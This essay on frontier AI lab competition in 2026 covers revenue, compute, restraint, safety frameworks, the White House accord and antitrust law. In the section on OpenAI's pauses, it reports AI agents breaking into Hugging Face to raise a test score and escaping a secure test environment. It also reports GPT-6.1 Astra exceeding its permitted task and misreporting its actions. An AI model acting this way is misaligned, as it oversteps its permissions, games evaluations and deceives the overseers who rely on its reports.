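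B supplies 75% of the increase in every row, but the effect of its growth ranges from $2 billion to $11 billion. A may also have caused part of B's $9 billion increase, if investors backed B only because A had shown that customers would pay.

### Measures that don't depend on size

A rival cares more about how good a lab's model is than about how much the lab spent on it. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's records, three equally strong labs each have 27% of the market. If one takes a lead of 0.05 units of capability, each rival's share falls only to 26%, but if the lead is one unit, each share falls to 5.5%. A small lab with a large lead can therefore put more pressure on its rivals than a big lab that has only drawn level.

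Visibility also matters, because investors react to what they hear about. On 8 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion, not the widely reported $70 billion. Other AI companies' shares fell sharply on the news, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), even though OpenAI had not lost any sales. The two figures came from different ways of counting the same business.

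The number of credible rivals affects how much difference one more lab makes. In Gan's model, a third lab adds more pressure to hurry than a fourth does.

People on LessWrong debated the same point by imagining mergers. One commenter thought that humanity would be no safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, partly because the other labs would keep racing. The commenter thought it would help if Alphabet took over both, because Alphabet has better security and less commercial need for rapid AI progress. Another participant objected that this ignores what could be done after each merger, and argued that having one fewer lab would make it easier to end the race later. They added that going from three equally matched labs to two would raise each lab's chance of winning from one in three to one in two, so each would gain more from making its own AI safe.

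Finally, labs with the same lead can use it differently. One might spend six months testing its model, while another starts training its next. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies on this kind of conduct. OpenAI led in risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral received failing grades. These positions can change quickly. Between the previous edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

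### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much revenue as OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). That implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. The table also uses the compute estimates and spending plans from earlier sections:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
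| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Revenue added since the second quarter | about $3.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Compute at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Future compute spending to 2030 | about $750 billion forecast | $451.6 billion under contract |

In the example with Labs A and B, the larger lab did most of the spending, but the smaller one supplied most of the growth. Here, Anthropic had 63% of the two labs' combined revenue in the third quarter and supplied 62% of the increase. The two shares are close because both companies grew at nearly the same rate.

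The two labs didn't grow at the same rate for long. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue had risen by 144%, according to Nolan. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was later flat for two months and ended November at about $50 billion, a fifth below what the company had hoped for. If Anthropic has kept growing since September, it accounts for nearly all of the two labs' combined growth since then. A ranking of labs by growth therefore depends on which months are compared.

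The revenue figures also exaggerate Anthropic's lead because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20. As Mills explains, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which here would be $80. Both methods are legitimate and give the same profit. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, which raised it by 40%. If the same adjustment applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's would be 1.2 times as large instead of 1.7.

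OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and it forecasts more compute spending to 2030 than Anthropic has contracted for. The figures in the last row of the table aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic will probably sign more contracts and OpenAI may not spend as much as it forecasts. Compute is a better guide than revenue to how fast a lab can do research, but revenue better reflects how many customers its rivals have lost.

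How close each lab is to the frontier depends on what we count as a good model. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model very smart but said OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of API spending (what software developers pay to build on models), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. A rival that tracked test results would have had more reason to worry about GPT-6.2 than one that tracked its own sales.

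OpenAI is still better known to the public than Anthropic, and more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. But Anthropic's stock market listing made it at least as visible to investors, whose money matters more for the race.

Some people who have worked at both labs say the two behave similarly. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at the two labs, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his view that both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. He is only one former employee, but few people can compare the labs from the inside.

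### Anthropic as a small actor

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives. At first, the company did research for internal use and gave cautious demonstrations. In 2023, people discussing its effect on the race could reasonably treat it as a minor competitor. Its revenue was still only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, that had grown twelvefold, and Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race".

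An argument that depended on Anthropic's size had to be redone within about a year. An argument that depended on Lab B's size would also need redoing, because Lab B goes from 9% of total spending to 43% in twelve months.

Anyone who judged Anthropic by its sales in 2023 would have missed how large its plans were. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a leaked investor presentation from that year promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". But start-ups often promise investors more than they deliver, so the presentation alone was weak evidence that Anthropic would become important.

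The rest of the field was growing too. There were very few frontier labs in 2021, but by the end of 2025 five labs each had the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s. So the argument that Anthropic is small has become much weaker since 2023, and the argument that the race would continue without it has become stronger.

### Whether one more lab matters

The participants in the 2023 LessWrong discussion who disagreed about release dates also disagreed about how much a careful lab would add to race pressure. The post under discussion listed building a successful and careful AI lab among the things that could help AI development go well. A commenter objected that a careful lab at the frontier would make the leading lab "feel the heat" and release models with less care. The post's author agreed but expected the effect to be small when there were many players, because the leader would feel plenty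 of pressure whatever any one of them did.

The commenter answered that there weren't many players, arguing that nobody else had deployed anything at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at ChatGPT's level for longer, and then at GPT-4 without plugins or a tool for running code. Each new feature from one company also pushed the other to find another way to stand out. The commenter distrusted arguments that others would have done the same thing anyway, because they assume too much certainty about what would have happened. One more serious lab can show investors that competing with the leader is possible, which brings in still more labs.

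The commenter also thought that a careful lab would come to oppose any rule that substantially slowed progress, because it has to attract investors and staff who don't want to hear that AI should slow down. The author replied that a rule binding every company need not hurt any one of them, and that large firms in other industries have supported regulation that slowed things down.

The post's author was more worried in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, than after the boom had started. That change makes sense if a new lab adds to race risk mainly by persuading investors that AI is worth funding, because most of them were already persuaded by 2023. It makes less sense if a new lab adds to the risk by taking customers, since Anthropic took far more of them in 2026 than in 2023.

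Another writer on LessWrong distinguishes making advanced AI come sooner from making the race worse. This writer thinks Anthropic now has only a small effect on timing, which comes mostly from being one of two or three real competitors that can push OpenAI to release models with less testing. Even if OpenAI's managers didn't care about catastrophes, they would have the same ordinary reasons as any company to delay a launch, such as fixing bugs and security holes, and a strong rival makes a company more willing to skip that work.

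The writer is more worried that an extra frontier lab makes the race seem real to everyone else. When a company says publicly that it wants AI to build better AI to gain a lasting advantage, other companies and governments may fear missing out and start their own programmes. They may also become more hostile to one another. This could happen even if no existing lab released anything sooner, and the evidence for it would be new entrants and government budgets. The effect is plausible while there are few labs, but it is hard to distinguish from the effect of the models themselves, which would have alarmed other governments whoever had built them.

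### The argument over Claude 3

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, about a year after GPT-4. Many people worried about AI safety thought the release had made the race worse, and a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to work out how.

If OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months earlier, it would have to take that time from pre-training, post-training, safety testing or product development. OpenAI needed to beat Claude 3, so it was unlikely to cut either kind of training, which left safety testing and product development. The writer didn't expect the next model to be dangerous enough for shorter testing to cause a catastrophe, but thought it could set a bad precedent for later models that were. Shorter testing could also backfire on OpenAI. If the model behaved as badly as Microsoft's Sydney had, the public reaction might force the company to test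 its successor more thoroughly.

Claude 3 could also have led OpenAI to move people and chips from safety research to capability research. The writer doubted that OpenAI would convert its existing safety teams, because their skills and motives were different. OpenAI could more easily assign new staff and chips to capability research, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

The writer concluded that Claude 3 probably wouldn't make OpenAI release anything sooner, because it was not far ahead of what OpenAI already had. A model as good as the one OpenAI planned for January 2025 might have made the company rethink its plans. Google had also published test results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 came out, so Anthropic was responsible only for what Claude 3 added to the pressure from Gemini Ultra.

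This matches the demand model, in which a lead of 0.05 units takes only one percentage point of the market from each rival. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3, which also fits the writer's prediction. But we don't know when OpenAI would have released GPT-5 without Claude 3, or how much testing it would have done. The argument also applied only to Claude 3. By early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated sales on OpenRouter, so OpenAI had much more reason to respond to Anthropic's later models.

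### What the founders did before they left OpenAI

Some critics think Anthropic's founders sped up AI more before they started the company than they have since. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the company's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, from which competitors as well as colleagues learned that larger models would be better.

According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips at once in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a large number. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and then hold the model back from release, so that it would have time to make the model safe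 before others caught up.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that this lost the time it was meant to gain. OpenAI published its methods and offered access to GPT-3, and researchers at rival companies then wanted to build their own large models.

The critic admits that the essay is not balanced and that the founders didn't act alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, Alec Radford had built the first GPT, and Altman supported the plan. If any of them would have gone ahead without Amodei, his effect was smaller than his role suggests.

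Even if the critic is right, the founders' past record is a poor guide to Anthropic's effect today, because closing Anthropic in 2026 would not undo GPT-3's effects. The LessWrong writer who thinks Anthropic now shortens timelines only a little also thinks that its founders' work at OpenAI, and their decision to start a new lab, probably shortened them significantly. The founders' record is more useful as evidence of how they might behave now, since they must again choose between moving fast to stay ahead and holding back.

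### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's own account

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, even though Anthropic itself warns that such systems could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suit it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

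The signatories disagree about how fast AI should develop. Some of them campaign to pause it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that others, such as Guillaume Verdon, founded or support a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. This second group presumably doesn't object to Anthropic for speeding up the field. The signatories share a dislike of a company that, in the words of the center's director Dan Hendrycks, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The statement also says that Anthropic's rivals are racing. It is therefore mainly a charge about honesty and power, and the number of signatures is not evidence that Anthropic adds more to the race than OpenAI does.

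Two of the signatories do make that stronger claim. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, says Anthropic started and accelerated the pursuit of it. As evidence, the institute cites Anthropic's statement in its share-sale filing that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. It also cites a report by the evaluator METR, which, according to the institute's summary, found that Anthropic's work had sped up AI development nearly twofold.

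These facts are better evidence than the signatures. They show that Anthropic is moving quickly, but we would need the same figures for OpenAI and Google to show that it is the worst offender. If the twofold speedup applies to research inside Anthropic, the effect on the whole field also depends on how much of that research rivals can copy.

The charge of self-serving lobbying matters for the race because a weak law could block a stronger common rule. In October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, according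 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz answered that people normally take a draft bill to be what its author is asking for.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gave Anthropic's own account of its effect on the race, arguing that the company could make AI less risky overall than if it didn't exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff whom other companies also want to hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

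Amodei concedes the critics' main point about speed. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. He and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic speeds up AI and that the present pace is too fast, but they disagree about whether its influence on other companies makes up for the acceleration.

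### When a careful lab's growth reduces risk

A careful lab might also reduce risk by taking business from careless ones. If people are going to spend the money on AI anyway, it seems better for a careful lab to have it. To see when this works, count each dollar that careless labs spend as one unit of danger, and each dollar that the careful lab spends as r units. For each dollar the careful lab adds, suppose the others lose d dollars of spending that they would otherwise have made, and add c dollars to keep up. Total danger falls only if

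r < d − c

Suppose Lab B is half as dangerous per dollar as Lab A, so r is 0.5, and count each $1 billion of A's spending as one unit of danger. If B grows by $9 billion, it adds 4.5 units. If 60% of that growth replaces spending by A, it removes 5.4 units, and total danger falls by 0.9. Now suppose A also spends an extra 20 cents for every dollar B adds, for fear of falling behind. That adds 1.8 units, so total danger rises by 0.9. If B were only 20% safer than A, more than 80% of its growth would have to replace A's spending for total danger to fall, even if A didn't react.

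Taking a rival's customers is not enough to reduce its spending, because it can keep spending investors' money. In late 2026, OpenAI's sales had stopped growing, but Huxiu reports that it expected to use up $45 billion of cash that year, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year. OpenAI had also raised its forecast for compute. Competition from Anthropic hadn't yet reduced OpenAI's spending, though it may later. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

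It also matters which labs lose customers. If Anthropic takes most of its customers from OpenAI, which led the safety index in risk assessment, it does little to shrink the labs that failed. It may even help one of them, because Anthropic rents compute from xAI's owner, SpaceX. Some of the rent covers the cost of the data centres, but any profit can pay for xAI's models.

The careful lab's defenders can reply that its influence on rivals matters more than the customers it takes. In the example where danger rises by 0.9 units, Lab A spends $13 billion. If Lab B's influence made each of those dollars 7% less dangerous, the increase would be canceled. A lab that changes how its rivals behave can therefore justify a lot of growth.

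Evidence for such influence is limited. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord of that month advocated similar steps across the industry. The writer on Claude 3 doubted that, without Anthropic's example, OpenAI would have written its own policy on when to stop scaling, but noted that METR had helped originate the idea, so OpenAI might have picked it up from METR. Copying is also harmful if the safety methods don't work, because every lab then feels safer than it is.

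One LessWrong commenter thinks critics compare Anthropic with the wrong alternative. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have led the field, and the commenter asks whether they would have done as much safety testing or worked as closely with the British government's AI Security Institute. The commenter rates Anthropic above OpenAI on most aspects of safety but still isn't sure whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. Mowshowitz makes the related point that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

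Both sides need to apply replaceability consistently. If other labs would soon have built what Anthropic built, Anthropic has little effect on the pace of AI, but others might also soon have proposed its safety practices. Someone who excuses Anthropic's speed for this reason can't also give it full credit for every safety practice its rivals adopted.

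## What happens when one lab holds back

If a lab's launches push rivals to spend more and move faster, holding a model back should have the opposite effect. Only a few cases can test this, and labs have held back to very different degrees. A lab can decide not to build a model, build it and tell nobody, let competitors find out about it, demonstrate it in public, or sell it to everyone. Each option gives rivals and investors more to react to than the one before. A lab can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the lab down.

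### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day GPT-4 came out. By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up a lot of publicity and investment.

Anthropic's restraint could delay the boom only until another company launched a popular chatbot. If Anthropic could have released Claude on 1 August 2022, and the public would have liked it as much as ChatGPT, then waiting delayed the boom by at most about 17 weeks. If Christiano is right that the field later makes up much of any delay, the lasting effect was smaller. Amodei now argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because safety researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. If so, a few extra weeks in 2022 were less useful than a few weeks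 would be today.

In an online discussion, one person suggested that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and put about 30% on the theory that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about an impressive Claude demo. This is a guess. OpenAI had worked on RLHF for years, so it didn't need Claude to get the idea, but news of a good rival chatbot could still have made it hurry. Another participant replied that it was OpenAI that chose to launch, and that without ChatGPT the hype would not have come for a while. Both could be right, because a leak can alarm one competitor without reaching investors or the public.

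### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. Most customers couldn't buy the model, so it took few sales from rivals. But Anthropic announced what the model could do, and rivals and investors could learn from the announcement as easily as from a full release.

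The government imposed the later restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

The labs did not choose these delays, so they weren't just postponing weak models. But the government restricted both leading labs within two months. If OpenAI moved more slowly that summer, it may have been obeying officials rather than relaxing because Anthropic's models were off the market.

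### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune reported a second pause on 26 September, after agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

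Labs can stop training one model while they release others they have already finished, so OpenAI's releases alone would have made it look as if it was speeding up. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of the second pause.

OpenAI had planned an October release for its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. It cancelled the launch in late September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

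OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 in October, but customers got no new model until GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks later than planned. That delay was significant for a company that had released three models in September. Holding back GPT-6.1 was only partly a sacrifice, though, because few businesses want to leave an AI system unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

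OpenAI also delayed its stock market flotation. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic went ahead with its own flotation in November, and OpenAI's absence may have helped it, since investors who wanted shares in a leading AI lab had no other newly listed one to buy.

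### Why a slower rival is hard to see

Outsiders can't observe how a rival responds when a lab holds back, because the response is to do less than it would have done. A striking launch, by contrast, may draw a public response, such as a rival model or the announcement of a new data centre. Suppose Lab B would release its next model in May if Lab A launched first, but in June if Lab A held back. If Lab A holds back, Lab B's model comes out in June, and anyone who hasn't seen Lab B's internal schedule can't tell whether it had always planned a June release.

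More cases would help, but researchers would need many, as they would for launches. If restraint by one lab delayed a rival's next release by two weeks on average, and release dates varied by about six weeks for other reasons, researchers would need 36 independent cases to estimate the delay with a standard error of one week.

The cases suggest that withholding one frontier product delays the public's access to something comparable by weeks or months. ChatGPT appeared within months of Anthropic's decision to keep Claude back, and OpenAI itself replaced GPT-6.1 within weeks. The release dates don't show whether rivals' research slowed during that time.

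### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models, or to delay their release, if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. The promise did not depend on rivals doing the same. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

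Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and those that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Models of racing give this argument some support. In Gan's main scenario, one lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a rule for all labs would.

The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement cite the decision as evidence against Anthropic. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, so outsiders learn little from one that a company can withdraw when competition gets tougher. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but those who make it also concede that competition changed what the company was willing to promise.

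By September 2026, Karpf and others thought Anthropic was winning the race, which is roughly the situation its remaining promise covers. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, saying that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. But the only step in his plan that Anthropic committed to alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He wrote that limiting the speed of progress would require coordination across the industry, and that pacing did not mean halting training.

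Others in the industry also make their restraint conditional. The legal website Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support an international effort. Such conditional promises can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm slows down if it can see the other doing so, but they have no effect if every lab waits for another to go first.

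### Whether safety practices spread through competition

A careful lab can also try to influence its rivals through what Amodei calls a "race to the top." If the lab succeeds, customers, staff and governments may come to expect every lab to take the same precautions.

The best test of Amodei's account so far is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a lab describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three compete for the same researchers, so this order fits his account.

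Other groups were also pushing labs to adopt safety policies, though. METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading labs to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. California law has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026.

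Anthropic's example may well have brought OpenAI's framework forward, but Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until a government deadline arrived. Officials can more easily demand a practice that one successful company already follows, so Anthropic may also have influenced Meta through the Seoul promise. To estimate Anthropic's own effect, we would have to know whether METR could have persuaded another lab to go first.

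Publishing a safety framework doesn't commit a lab to much. Anthropic removed its promise to pause and still has a framework. Competition can also weaken a framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The promise to admit outside evaluators spread much faster. Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, so Anthropic may only have brought the decision forward.

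The difference in risk to a lab probably helps explain why evaluators' access spread and promises to pause did not. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains, large shared losses if everyone defects, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, and little to gain from defecting while others cooperate. A lab that admits evaluators loses little if its rivals refuse to do the same. If it pauses for six months and they carry on, it could lose most of its customers. Competing labs therefore seem likely to adopt precautions that carry little risk for them and leave out those that would make them fall behind.

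### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

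1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by models to get into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

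The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

A company could follow all four layers perfectly and double its speed, because it still decides how much compute to spend on research, when to train its next model and when to release it. It also doesn't have to publish the audit results.

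Better controls could still make AI safer at any given speed, but in Gan's model, labs respond to the lower risk by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept to their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing labs instead raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the improvement is lost. These figures come from an assumed scenario, and real labs may not follow the model so closely, but the result is a reason not to count on audits to slow labs down.

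A common rule would directly limit every lab's speed. It might cap the share of compute each lab can spend on capability research, or forbid labs from training a model above a certain size until evaluators have approved the previous one. Labs that obeyed would not fall behind one another, but a lab that secretly cheated would still gain, so the rule would need inspectors with access to unreleased models. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do part of that job.

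### What competition law allows

If all the labs agreed to develop models more slowly, they might be breaking the law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Joint safety work that leaves each company free to compete is more likely to be legal. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier, because customers get less for their money than they would if the companies competed.

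Companies may avoid even legal cooperation if they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly reduce risk. An article in Lawfare suggests that the government could say in advance that it will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate implies.

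In September, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. AI companies later sought a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

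In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a release race, two colluding labs released models less often than competing ones to raise their profits, not for safety. An outsider would have trouble telling such a slowdown from a responsible one. Labs that slow down for safety could make their case more convincing by agreeing to limits on research speed that left them free to compete on price and serve as many customers as they liked.

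Antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they can't be taken as representative of expert opinion. One contributor doubted that courts could accept safety as a justification. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

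Coordination between labs is no easier under European antitrust law. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The EU's top antitrust official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

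The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They cite as evidence the essay and the approving replies that Altman, Elon Musk ("Dario is right") and Demis Hassabis posted the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI released two new models within about two weeks, so if there was an agreement, it had not visibly slowed the company's releases.

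According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If Congress set the same speed limit for every lab, the labs could obey it without making an agreement with one another, so they would not need an antitrust exemption. Such a law would need a majority in Congress and the signature of the president, who has told the labs to police themselves.
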